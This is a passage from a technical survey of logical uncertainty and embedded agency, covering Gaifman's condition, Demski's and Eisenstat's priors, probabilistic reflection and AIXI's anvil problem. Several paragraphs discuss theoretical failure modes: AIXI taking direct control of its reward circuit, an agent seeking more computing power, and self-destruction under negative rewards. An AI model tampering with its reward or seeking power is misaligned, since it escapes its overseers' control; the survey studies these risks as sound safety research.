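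They wanted to give positive probability to every consistent sentence, but that can conflict with Gaifman's condition. Suppose we observe an infinite sequence of bits. The sentence "some bit is 0" is consistent with the first bit being 1, the second being 1, and so on through all the ordinary numbers, because logic permits nonstandard models. These contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and the 0 could be at one of those. If an assignment gives positive probability to such models, its probability that all the bits are 1 does not approach certainty, however many 1s we observe.

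Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment $P$ over Peano arithmetic that satisfies Gaifman's condition gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, including the undecidable sentences. The proof builds up from simple sentences to complicated ones. The axioms settle every statement that a finite calculation can check, so $P$ agrees with the truth on those. If $P$ agrees with the truth on all the instances of a "for every" sentence, the limit in Gaifman's condition makes it agree on the sentence too.

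This makes $P$ extremely uncomputable. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose that a formula defined a function $g(\varphi,n)$ that always lies within $2^{-n}$ of $P(\varphi)$. Then the condition

$$\text{for every } n,\quad |1-g(\varphi,n)|\le 2^{-n}$$

would hold exactly when $P(\varphi)=1$, i.e. when $\varphi$ is true. We would have a formula for arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. So $P$ lies outside every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and a halting oracle, or any of the stronger oracles higher up, would not be enough to compute it.

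Gaifman and Marc Snir knew this in 1982. They studied a language that adds predicates for observations to arithmetic, and assumed that all arithmetical truths have probability 1. They called a probability assignment definable if arithmetic could define its values on simple sentences about the observations, because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this makes the arithmetic pointless, since the only sentences with definable probabilities are then those that contain no arithmetic beyond names for numbers.

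A weaker version of Gaifman's condition also has a drawback. *Logical Induction* credits Will Sawin and Abram Demski (2013) with the proof that no algorithm can approximate an assignment like the one that Hutter and colleagues constructed. Their argument also covers any coherent, limit-computable $P$ that gives probability 1 to every true $\Pi_1$ sentence, such as "this program never halts". If a $\Pi_2$ sentence such as "this program halts on every input" is false, the program runs forever on some particular input. The $\Pi_1$ sentence saying so is true and has probability 1, so the $\Pi_2$ sentence has probability 0. Now suppose that every true $\Pi_2$ sentence had positive probability. Then a $\Pi_2$ sentence would be true exactly when the approximations to its probability eventually stay above some positive number. That is a $\Sigma_2$ condition, and no $\Sigma_2$ condition holds for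 exactly the true $\Pi_2$ sentences. $P$ must therefore give probability 0 to some true $\Pi_2$ sentence, and no evidence can lead a Bayesian to raise that probability.

### Coherence without Gaifman's condition

If we drop Gaifman's condition and keep coherence, limit-computable assignments exist. Mercier and colleagues use a standard construction from logic. They go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case they accept its negation. A halting oracle can decide whether a sentence is refuted, so the resulting theory is limit computable. The theory is complete, and giving its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0 is coherent. A weighted mixture of several such theories gives some undecidable sentences intermediate probabilities, which evidence can change.

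But no coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic is computable. If one were, an algorithm could go through the sentences in order and keep each sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds to have positive probability together with everything kept so far. At least one of them always does, and the algorithm can detect this by approximating the probabilities closely enough. The kept sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradiction has probability 0. The algorithm would therefore produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

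Lower semicomputability, which was enough for the universal prior, doesn't help here. In a coherent assignment, rising lower bounds on $P(\neg\varphi)$ give falling upper bounds on $P(\varphi)$, so any coherent assignment that is lower semicomputable is also computable.

Like Sterkenburg, Mercier and colleagues doubt that limit computability helps finite reasoners much. They add that long-run results in statistics usually come with a rate of convergence, which a limit-computable probability lacks. Regardless of this objection, the proof shows that a computable reasoner must violate coherence with the axioms of arithmetic somewhere.

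### Reasoners who have not finished deducing

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that the violation need not be irrational, because a person can know $A$, and know that $A$ implies $B$, without having put the two together. He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, where something is personally possible for you if you do not know it to be false. Coherence then constrains your beliefs only relative to those possibilities. Before you calculate the googolth digit, odd and even are both personally possible, and you may assign each a probability of 0.5. The calculation rules out one of them, so you have to revise your probabilities even though you have observed nothing new about the world.

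Hacking's proposal specifies which beliefs are permissible, but not how far an unfinished deduction should change them. Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a more definite account, which *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) summarizes. A reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and its beliefs have to respect only those deductions in which every step belongs to that set. Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed that $2^{67}-1$ is prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it isn't, and Mersenne's mistake, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implies that 0 equals 1. Under full coherence, he would therefore have no sensible beliefs. On Gaifman's account he was coherent, because the deduction passes through sentences he had never considered.

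In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Hahn states the conditions for a finite set $S$ of sentences. The trivially true sentence has probability 1. The probability of a sentence $\varphi$ is the sum of the probabilities of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" and "$\varphi$ and not $\psi$", if those sentences are in $S$. Two equivalent sentences have the same probability if some proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in $S$. An algorithm can check all three conditions.

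But many assignments pass the check, and Hahn lists further properties that the workshop wanted. As $S$ grows, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences are added. A sentence of length $\ell$ that coherence doesn't rule out should get at least $2^{-\ell}$, so that the reasoner never dismisses a short claim too early. Conditioning should be fast. If 90% of a long list of sentences are true, each sentence in the list should get a probability of about 0.9 unless logic requires a different value.

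### Random theories

The requirement about length resembles the universal prior, with sentences in place of programs. Demski first considers using the universal prior $M$ directly, by numbering all the sentences and letting the $n$-th bit of a sequence record whether the $n$-th sentence is true. But $M$ treats these bits like any others, so even after we condition on $A$ being true, it still gives some probability to $\neg A$ being true. Programs also have to print their bits in order, while a search for proofs finds theorems in no particular order.

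Demski's own prior generates a random theory. It draws sentences one at a time from a simple random grammar, in which shorter sentences tend to be more probable, and rejects any that contradicts those it has already accepted. The process never stops, but for each sentence $\varphi$ it eventually accepts either $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$, and $P(\varphi)$ is the probability that it accepts $\varphi$.

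Suppose the grammar can produce only four sentences about a sequence of bits. It produces the law "every bit is 1" and its negation with probability 0.1 each, and "the fifth bit is 0" and its negation with probability 0.4 each.

| First sentence drawn | Chance | Chance that the law ends up in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit is 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Some bit is not 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The fifth bit is 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
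| The fifth bit is 1 | 0.4 | 1/2 |

The law has probability $0.1+0.4\cdot\tfrac12=0.3$, although the grammar produces it as often as its negation, because more sentences can rule it out. "The fifth bit is 1" has probability 0.55. If we observe that this bit is 1, ordinary conditioning raises the law's probability to $0.3/0.55$, or about 0.55.

Demski proves that the assignment is coherent. Provable sentences never contradict the sentences already accepted, so each one is eventually drawn and accepted, and gets probability 1. Refutable sentences get 0. An undecidable sentence gets a value strictly between 0 and 1, because either it or its negation could be the first sentence drawn. For arithmetic, the process starts with the axioms already accepted.

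No algorithm can run the process exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. To approximate $P(\varphi)$, Demski's procedure generates many theories and gives each one a longer time limit $t$ than the last:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence and add it to the list.
3. Search for a contradiction for time $t$, and remove the new sentence if one turns up.
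4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$ is drawn, and record which one it was.
5. Increase $t$ and start again with an empty list.

The fraction of theories that contain $\varphi$ converges to $P(\varphi)$, because a long enough search finds every contradiction. Until the search reaches a sentence's proof, which may be very long, the procedure treats the sentence like an undecidable one. "The googolth digit is odd" and "the googolth digit is even" are about equally long, so each would get a probability of roughly 0.5 until the search is long enough to include the calculation. Demski proves nothing about how good these early estimates are, and says that the prior is not a complete solution to the problem of logical omniscience.

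The prior doesn't satisfy Gaifman's condition, so the probability of a law need not approach 1 as more of its instances are confirmed. Demski considers this undesirable in some applications, though it matches what first-order logic allows. He conjectures that the prior predicts bits about as well as a version of the universal prior whose programs may print bits in any order, in the sense that each needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs. Dominance in the usual sense would limit the difference to a constant amount. Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant later tried a variant, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, that samples Turing machines instead of individual sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the variant lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction on empirical data, although the argument is a proof sketch with an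 acknowledged gap.

Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, found a more specific fault in Demski's prior, which Hahn's note explains. The fault appears when the prior is conditioned on exactly 90% of $10^{100}$ logically unrelated sentences being true. The random process flips a fair coin for each sentence it reaches. After about $2\cdot10^{99}$ flips, 10% of the sentences are false, so it has to make all the others true. If it reached the sentences in a random order, each would be true with probability 0.9. But it tends to reach short sentences first, so these get a probability of about 0.5, even though there is no good reason to think they are more likely to be false.

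This fault matters for an agent. An agent that knows a program answers "yes" on 90% of inputs would want to assign probability 0.9 to "yes" on input 7, and the number 7 has a short name. At the workshop, Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment that maximizes an entropy-like quantity, partly because it might be easier to compute. Hahn calls this and the other suggested repairs unpolished.

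In a 2014 report, Christiano gave up full coherence. According to MIRI, the report proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations, and the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency without losing useful inferences. With the constraints relaxed, provable sentences no longer automatically get probability 1, and refutable sentences no longer automatically get 0, so the reasoner can be uncertain about them as it can about undecidable sentences. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, which lets a single framework cover both mathematical and empirical uncertainty.

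### Probabilities of probabilities

An agent that reasons about itself also needs sentences about its own beliefs. Tarski's theorem is again an obstacle, as is a related result by Martin Löb. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems trustworthy, so an AI that approves its successors by proof might have to give each one a weaker system than the last.

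In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that probabilities get around part of this obstacle. Add to the language a symbol for $P$ itself, and write $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ for the name of the sentence $\varphi$. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1 .$$

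If the probability that $P$ assigns to $\varphi$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, then $P$ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow but must have some width, so $P$ describes its own values to any finite precision, but not exactly.

This small gap is enough to avoid the usual paradox. Let $G$ be a sentence equivalent to "$P$ gives $G$ a probability below 0.3". If $P(G)$ were below 0.3, the principle would require $P$ to assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to $G$, which is a contradiction. If $P(G)$ were above 0.3, $P$ would have to assign probability 0 to $G$, which is also a contradiction. So $P(G)$ must be exactly 0.3, which the principle allows. $P$ then assigns probability 1 to its value for $G$ being between 0.299 and 0.301, but probability 0.3 to that value being very slightly less than 0.3.

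Christiano and his coauthors prove that coherent assignments of this kind exist. For each assignment, they consider all the coherent assignments that describe it correctly, as the principle requires. A fixed-point theorem from topology then yields an assignment that describes itself correctly. The proof gives no method for finding one, and no coherent assignment over arithmetic is computable.

### Steering a mathematician with true theorems

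A computable reasoner might give up coherence with the axioms and learn their consequences gradually, by conditioning on each theorem as somebody proves it. Demski proved that such a reasoner's beliefs may never settle, because someone who chooses which theorems to show it, whom he called a troll, can push its belief in an undecidable sentence up and down forever.

Imagine a mathematician whose probabilities are computable. They obey propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or" and "not", and they are positive for every sentence that the axioms don't refute. Let $A$ be an undecidable sentence. To lower her belief in it, the troll looks for a sentence $B$ such that the axioms prove "$A$ implies $B$" but $P(B\mid A)\le\tfrac12$, and shows her the proof. Her odds on $A$ become

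$$\frac{P(A\mid A\to B)}{P(\neg A\mid A\to B)}=\frac{P(A\land B)}{P(\neg A)}=P(B\mid A)\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} ,$$

which is at most half of what they were. The theorem excludes the cases in which $A$ is true and $B$ false, and it excludes nothing on the side of $\neg A$. If she starts at 1/2 and $P(B\mid A)$ is exactly 1/2 each time, her belief in $A$ falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9.

The troll can always find such a $B$. Otherwise every consequence of $A$ would have a conditional probability above 1/2, and every sentence that $A$ refutes would have one below 1/2. An algorithm could then separate the consequences of $A$ from the sentences that $A$ refutes by computing $P(B\mid A)$. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. (If the probabilities are computable only approximately, the argument works with 2/3 in place of 1/2.)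 The updated probabilities still meet all the assumptions, so the troll can repeat the process. To raise her belief, he uses consequences of $\neg A$ in the same way.

She never hears anything false, and she always updates by Bayes' rule. The usual theorem that a Bayesian's beliefs converge doesn't protect her. It guarantees convergence only with probability 1 under her own prior, and that prior gives probability 0 to all the theorems he shows her being true together. If that probability were positive, her beliefs would have to converge as she conditioned on more and more of the theorems. This is a failure of realizability within mathematics, since her prior gives the true theory probability 0.

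### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that resists the troll, and Demski presented it in an illustrated post in 2018. Updating uses both a theorem and the fact that somebody has shown it. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* similarly describes a listener who distinguishes a sentence X from the event that a speaker claims X at a certain time.

The mathematician now assumes that theorems reach her by a lottery. Each sentence $\varphi$ has a fixed positive weight $\mu(\varphi)$, and the weights add up to 1. The lottery draws sentences one by one and rejects any that propositional logic alone shows to contradict earlier draws. She can check this with a truth table, so she can compute the probabilities to any accuracy. She treats the theorems she has seen as the first draws. Her belief in $A$ is the probability that the lottery, continued from there, draws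 $A$ rather than $\neg A$.

While $A$ is still open, the next draw is $A$ with probability at least $\mu(A)$ and $\neg A$ with probability at least $\mu(\neg A)$, so her belief in $A$ stays between $\mu(A)$ and $1-\mu(\neg A)$. If $\mu(A)$ and $\mu(\neg A)$ are both 0.1, no sequence of theorems can move her belief below 0.1 or above 0.9 without settling $A$.

Her belief also converges. A new theorem affects the lottery only by removing the sentences it contradicts. A removed sentence never comes back, and the total weight is 1, so the weight the troll can still remove shrinks towards zero. Later draws depend on earlier ones, but $A$ or $\neg A$ is very likely to come up within a limited number of draws, so the chance of $A$ converges along with the lottery. The limit depends on which theorems she eventually sees, but not on their order. If she sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, her beliefs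 converge to Demski's random-theory prior with the axioms accepted from the start. The probabilities of provable sentences then tend to 1, those of refutable sentences to 0, and those of undecidable sentences to values strictly between 0 and 1.

Convergence doesn't require theorems to be drawn at random, but the quality of her beliefs along the way may well depend on it, and a troll doesn't choose theorems at random. The prior also doesn't guarantee that she will notice patterns among theorems before she sees the proofs. Because its limit is Demski's prior, it has the same problem with the 90% statement. The logical inductors of 2016, which also give up coherence at finite times, have much stronger guarantees about patterns.

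Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable way to assign probabilities that lets a reasoner learn logic without knowing all of it in advance. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" becomes certain of $B$. Eisenstat's prior meets that requirement because the lottery rejects $\neg B$ once those two sentences have been drawn.

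## 2009 to 2015: an agent that is part of the world it predicts

Better probabilities for mathematical sentences would fix only one of the universal prior's two faults. The other is that it treats the predictor as being outside the world it predicts, whereas a real agent runs on hardware that its surroundings can damage.

### The anvil argument

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating him. Critics call this arrangement Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

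Eliezer Yudkowsky named the best-known objection the anvil problem. In this thought experiment, someone runs AIXI on a powerful enough computer, connects it to a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI designs its own experiments, and one day it drops an anvil on its computer to find out what happens. It has compared many predictions of what it would observe after the impact, without understanding that the computer does its thinking.

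The critics trace this to the fact that AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, so no amount of evidence can convince it that it is part of the world it observes. The computable variant AIXItl has a similar problem, because its own program is too long for it to consider. It could still learn a lot about the computer it runs on by observing the computer's shadow, its reflection in a mirror or the dent it leaves in a wall. But it would treat that computer as just another object in its environment, and would not conclude that its own reasoning depends on it.

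The critics also object that AIXI maximizes only its rewards, so once it learns which circuit delivers them, it will choose to control that circuit directly. This is correct by AIXI's own standard, but it is a problem for anyone who wants AIXI to do something else. The critics add that AIXI's plans assume it will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle, so it has no reason to improve its hardware.

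### Hypotheses about a world that contains the agent

One proposed remedy splits each hypothesis into two parts. The first describes a physical world. The second is a bridge rule that matches physical events to experiences, such as a certain voltage in a memory chip to seeing a white pixel. AIXI has a single, permanent bridge rule, under which it perceives whatever the environment program prints. If the rules could vary, the prior would favour simple worlds and simple rules, and the agent would learn about both from its data. The agent could then keep its model of physics and revise the rule when engineers install a second camera. If an anvil crushed the chip, the agent's experience would stop because the rule would have no more events to translate.

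Researchers call the search for such a theory naturalized induction. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes it as learning models of the world that include the agent itself, and adds a third component, the agent's knowledge of itself through introspection. MIRI is unsure that this is the right structure, partly because each hypothesis then describes a world as if seen from outside. The proposal also did not specify a prior over bridge rules. Such a prior would have to penalize contrived rules heavily, since a complicated enough rule can match almost any experience to almost any lump of matter.

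Wei Dai thought that bridge rules might be unnecessary. In 2009 he had proposed updateless decision theory, which treats an agent's decision as a fact about what its decision procedure outputs. Logical facts constrain physical objects. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. In the same way, the agent can ask what would follow in each possible world if its procedure gave output X on input Y. It would see that in a world where the anvil falls, fewer events depend on its output afterward. This reduces the problem to logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky replied that the reduction leaves most of the problem unsolved, because it supplies neither a prior over worlds nor a way to recognize which physical processes carry out the procedure.

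Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring attempted a formal definition in 2012, under the name space-time embedded intelligence. They proposed several degrees of embedding, and in the most extreme one the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. We can write the idea schematically as

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{h}\rho(h\mid\pi)\,u(h).$$

Here $\pi$ is a string of bits that a designer could place in the world, $\rho(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability of the world's history $h$ if the designer does so, and $u(h)$ is the value of that history. The formula contains one maximum, which the designer takes before the history begins, whereas AIXI's formula has a maximum in every cycle because it assumes the agent will still be there to choose. In Orseau and Ring's model, the world runs the agent and may slow it down, rewrite it or erase it. An agent that thinks for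 too long, or drops an anvil on itself, scores badly because the resulting history has a low value.

This solves the anvil problem for the designer. MIRI objects that the designer still reasons about reality from outside, with more intelligence than anything inside. The formula identifies the best agent to install without explaining what that agent should believe, or how it could form those beliefs with the resources it has. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the extreme model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that much can be learned about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

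In 2015, Nate Soares divided the subject into two problems. The first is how an agent can infer from its sensory data a universe that contains and computes it, and the second is how it can learn to achieve goals in that universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had posed the corresponding problems for a reasoner outside the world, but Soares offered no counterpart to their solutions.

### Lost probability as a chance of death

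The anvil argument is wrong on one point if it claims that AIXI has no hypotheses on which its experience ends. AIXI's environments are semimeasures, and some of them stop producing percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, that chance is

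$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

A policy chooses an action in response to a percept, so an agent that gets no percept can never act again.

They prove that a reward-maximizing agent values this kind of death exactly as it would value a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. This is true even if nobody programs the agent with a concept of death. But the 0 is fixed, so how attractive death is to the agent depends on the scale of the other rewards.

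Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that shows the effect if we extend it a little. In every cycle, the agent can take a reward of 1 safely or try for a reward of 2, with a probability of 1/2 that the environment ends before paying. A reward in cycle $t$ counts $2^{-t}$ times its face value. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth

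$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac23 .$$

So the safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. If the environment could never end, both policies would lose the same amount and the agent's preference would not change. Because it can end, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky policy −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy.

Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it dies as soon as it can. They suggest tentatively that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, because the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, rather than improve itself further. They admit that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it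 a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, and surviving can make it underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same percepts. On one, the environment ends with probability 1/2 in each cycle, and on the other it never ends. After AIXI survives 10 cycles, the risky hypothesis has given the history a probability of $2^{-10}$ and the safe one a probability of 1. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the safe hypothesis, so AIXI estimates its chance of dying in the next cycle at about 0.0005. If the risky hypothesis is true, the chance is still 0.5. AIXI can't correct this error, because the only evidence for the risky hypothesis would be the environment ending, after which AIXI learns nothing.

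Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment with a risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk tends to 0 as it keeps surviving. The limit matters little in the example, since the agent will almost certainly die long before reaching it. But the agent starts becoming overconfident with the first cycle it survives.

AIXI can keep believing in dangers that it never tests. An agent that always chooses a safe action over jumping off a cliff gets no evidence about whether the fall would kill it, so the relative weight it gives the two possibilities does not change.

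The anvil is such a case, and the critics have a second argument about it. A program that halts when the anvil lands needs a few more instructions than a similar program that doesn't halt. If those instructions take 10 bits, the odds against halting are 1,024 to 1, and no observation before the impact will change them. So AIXI can consider its own death but might give it too little probability to refrain from the experiment. The argument is plausible, but nobody has proved it. A program that continues after the impact also has to specify what a crushed camera shows, and which of the two programs is shorter may depend on the universal machine.

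The missing probability may have nothing to do with death. A program can stop printing because it has entered an infinite loop, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such failures tend to coincide with an agent's destruction. They propose to treat the missing probability as total ignorance. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. A cautious agent evaluates each policy under the least favourable distribution in the set, which amounts to calculating a Choquet integral, a form of expected value for non-additive probabilities.

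If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same result as the death reading. The two readings differ once we subtract 3 from every reward. The lowest possible reward is then −3, so the missing probability counts as −3 in every later cycle. The safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −7/3, so the agent still plays safe. Wyeth and Hutter also find that the Choquet version is slightly easier to compute. But this reading removes AIXI's most direct way of representing the agent's destruction by the anvil.

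### What AIXI could learn from tampering

Hutter has always denied that AIXI would drop the anvil on itself. He points out that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly managed not to destroy themselves. When Wyeth discussed this with him, they eventually realized they were thinking of different agents. The usual definition of AIXI doesn't specify how it should act after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen.

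Suppose engineers put electrodes into AIXI's hardware and make it take a few bad actions. Under the natural extension of the definition, AIXI continues as if someone else had chosen those actions. It does not treat them as evidence about how its environment works, so it cannot learn that physical events in the computer affect its choices.

Wyeth's modified agent ignores the record of its past actions. Instead, in each cycle it recomputes what it would have done at every earlier step, given the percepts, and treats the results as its past actions. It therefore treats any interference with its actions as part of the environment. Let $f$ be a rule that turns intended actions into the ones that actually occur, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment that first applies $f$ to the agent's actions and then responds as $\mu$ would. Wyeth proves that every sequence of percepts has the same probability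 when the modified agent acts in $\mu$ under interference $f$ as when ordinary AIXI acts in $\mu_f$. If $f$ is computable, the modified agent handles interference as well as AIXI handles any other environment.

The argument applying this theorem to the anvil problem is informal. Engineers would first tamper with the hardware in harmless ways while the agent watched its own body. The agent would learn that the laws of physics determine how often its body carries out its intentions, and infer that crushing the computer would probably disrupt its actions permanently. It would learn to protect the computer while still not believing that its choices come from there, just as people with mistaken theories of the mind protect their heads.

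The humans in Hutter's comparison also had pain to protect them, and people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. Wyeth accepts that designers might have to penalize damage while the agent is still learning. The theorem concerns an agent that always computes its intended action exactly. An approximation that receives more computing power might mistake its earlier, worse decisions for interference. That might give it a reason to seek more computing power, but Wyeth could not prove this.

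### A pattern in every second bit

It might seem simpler to drop the special treatment of actions and apply the universal prior to everything that happens, including the agent's own behaviour. Whether this works depends on a problem that has nothing to do with agents. Consider a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it:

$$00\;11\;11\;00\;11\;00\;00\;\ldots$$

In some binary sequences, the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern but the odd-numbered bits can be anything. If a computable source generates the odd bits, the usual convergence theorem shows that Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even ones. The theorem doesn't apply if the odd bits follow no computable law. Hutter asked whether Solomonoff induction still learns to predict the even bits in that case, and the question remained on his list of open problems in 2009.

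Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, answered it after experts had tried for six years. For some choices of the odd bits, the probability that $M$ gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The rescaled version,

$$M_{\mathrm{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

does converge to 1, however an adversary picks the odd bits.

The proof of the failure starts with finite strings after which $M$ expects the sequence to end. Fix a number $n$ and build a string $z$ bit by bit. Run the approximation of $M$ from below until it shows that one of the two possible extensions of $z$ has a probability above $2^{-n}$, then append the other bit. Each step uses up more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process stops after finitely many steps, and then

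$$M(z0)+M(z1)\le 2^{1-n}.$$

But $z$ itself is quite probable. A program that contains a description of $n$ can construct $z$, print it and print nothing more, so $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. Since $K(n)$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $n$, the chance that any bit follows $z$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings together, each extreme enough to outweigh the effect of everything before it, and then write every bit twice. Adding a short translator to a program that stops after some part of the original sequence gives a program that stops just before an even bit of the doubled sequence. So before infinitely many even bits, $M$ assigns at least a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending there.

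In the long run, $M$ still gives the correct bit a higher probability than the wrong one. Suppose it gives the correct bit 0.3, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.699. Rescaling the two bits' probabilities to sum to 1 raises that of the correct bit to about 0.997. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability $M$ gives to the correct even bit never falls below some positive constant, so one can still use $M$ to guess the bit.

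For the rescaled version to succeed, it requires a computable rule that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. The rule must always give an answer, never be wrong on the actual sequence, and make infinitely many predictions. Suppose a program prints the wrong bit at one of the predicted positions. Another program can use the rule to find the first mistake and cut off the output there, so that it prints a single finite string and stops. For each string $y$, the programs that print $y$ and stop have a total weight of at most a constant times $2^{-K(y)}$, and changing the last bit of $y$ changes $K(y)$ by at most a constant. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had shown that this weight becomes negligible compared with $M(y)$ as $y$ runs through longer and longer prefixes of any infinite sequence. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore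 tends to 0.

Until then, rescaling $M$, as Solomonoff preferred, had made no difference to results about prediction. The new theorem gives no rate of convergence and covers only deterministic patterns. The question remains open for patterns that hold only most of the time, such as even bits that copy the odd ones nine times out of ten.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI takes its actions as given, so its hypotheses gain nothing by explaining them. This answers a worry of Christiano's, that AIXI would eventually attribute its actions to the computer it runs on and conclude that its choices have no effect. But it also keeps the agent outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. If $h$ is the history so far, its probability for the next percept is

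$$\frac{M(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h\,a_t)} .$$

Joint AIXI plans to maximize expected reward under these probabilities. Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023, also predicts its own behaviour, but it assumes from the start that agent and environment are independent.

In joint AIXI, an action is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. Under the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. AIXI expects 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from going left and 0.1 from going right, so it goes left, even though the action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an action, as AIXI does.

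Theorists had generally assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions and ask whether the agent's beliefs about its percepts still become accurate.

Their test case is an environment in which the reward is 1 if the agent plays 1 and 0 if it plays 0. The history is then a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it. For some action sequences, infinitely many of joint AIXI's forecasts for the correct reward stay below a number less than 1, so the product of all its forecasts falls to 0. AIXI's own mixture includes the copying environment, which predicts every reward with certainty, so by dominance the corresponding product for AIXI never falls below a fixed positive number. The results for joint AIXI depend on whether one rescales the prior:

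| Alleged failure | Status | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs can fail to converge in a trivially simple environment | Proved | Prior not rescaled; the reward copies the action; an adversary picks the actions |
| Its beliefs do not dominate AIXI's | Proved | The same |
| Its own unpredictable actions keep it from learning its environment | Refuted | Rescaled prior; the environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, and never stops producing percepts; any actions |
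| The same failure in environments that involve chance | Open | Rescaled prior |
| It behaves badly when it chooses its own actions | Open | Either prior |

Both proved failures require an adversary, and joint AIXI might never choose the damaging actions itself. The refutation guarantees only that forecasts of the percepts that follow the agent's actual actions eventually become accurate, with no bound on how long this takes. It doesn't cover actions the agent doesn't try, so it doesn't show that the agent will earn much reward.

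Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's beliefs either, because each may predict better on some histories. They also describe a mixture that dominates both. It combines each joint hypothesis's predictions of percepts given actions, and updates the weights only on how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts. Hypotheses that link actions to outcomes only by correlation remain in the mixture, but they no longer gain weight by predicting the agent's actions.

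None of these constructions puts the agent's own policy into its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective oracles do this better. With a reflective oracle, an agent and the environments it considers are equally hard to compute, so the agent has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's. A later answer to the selected-bits failure also uses reflective oracles.

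## 2015 to 2016: predictors that can model predictors like themselves

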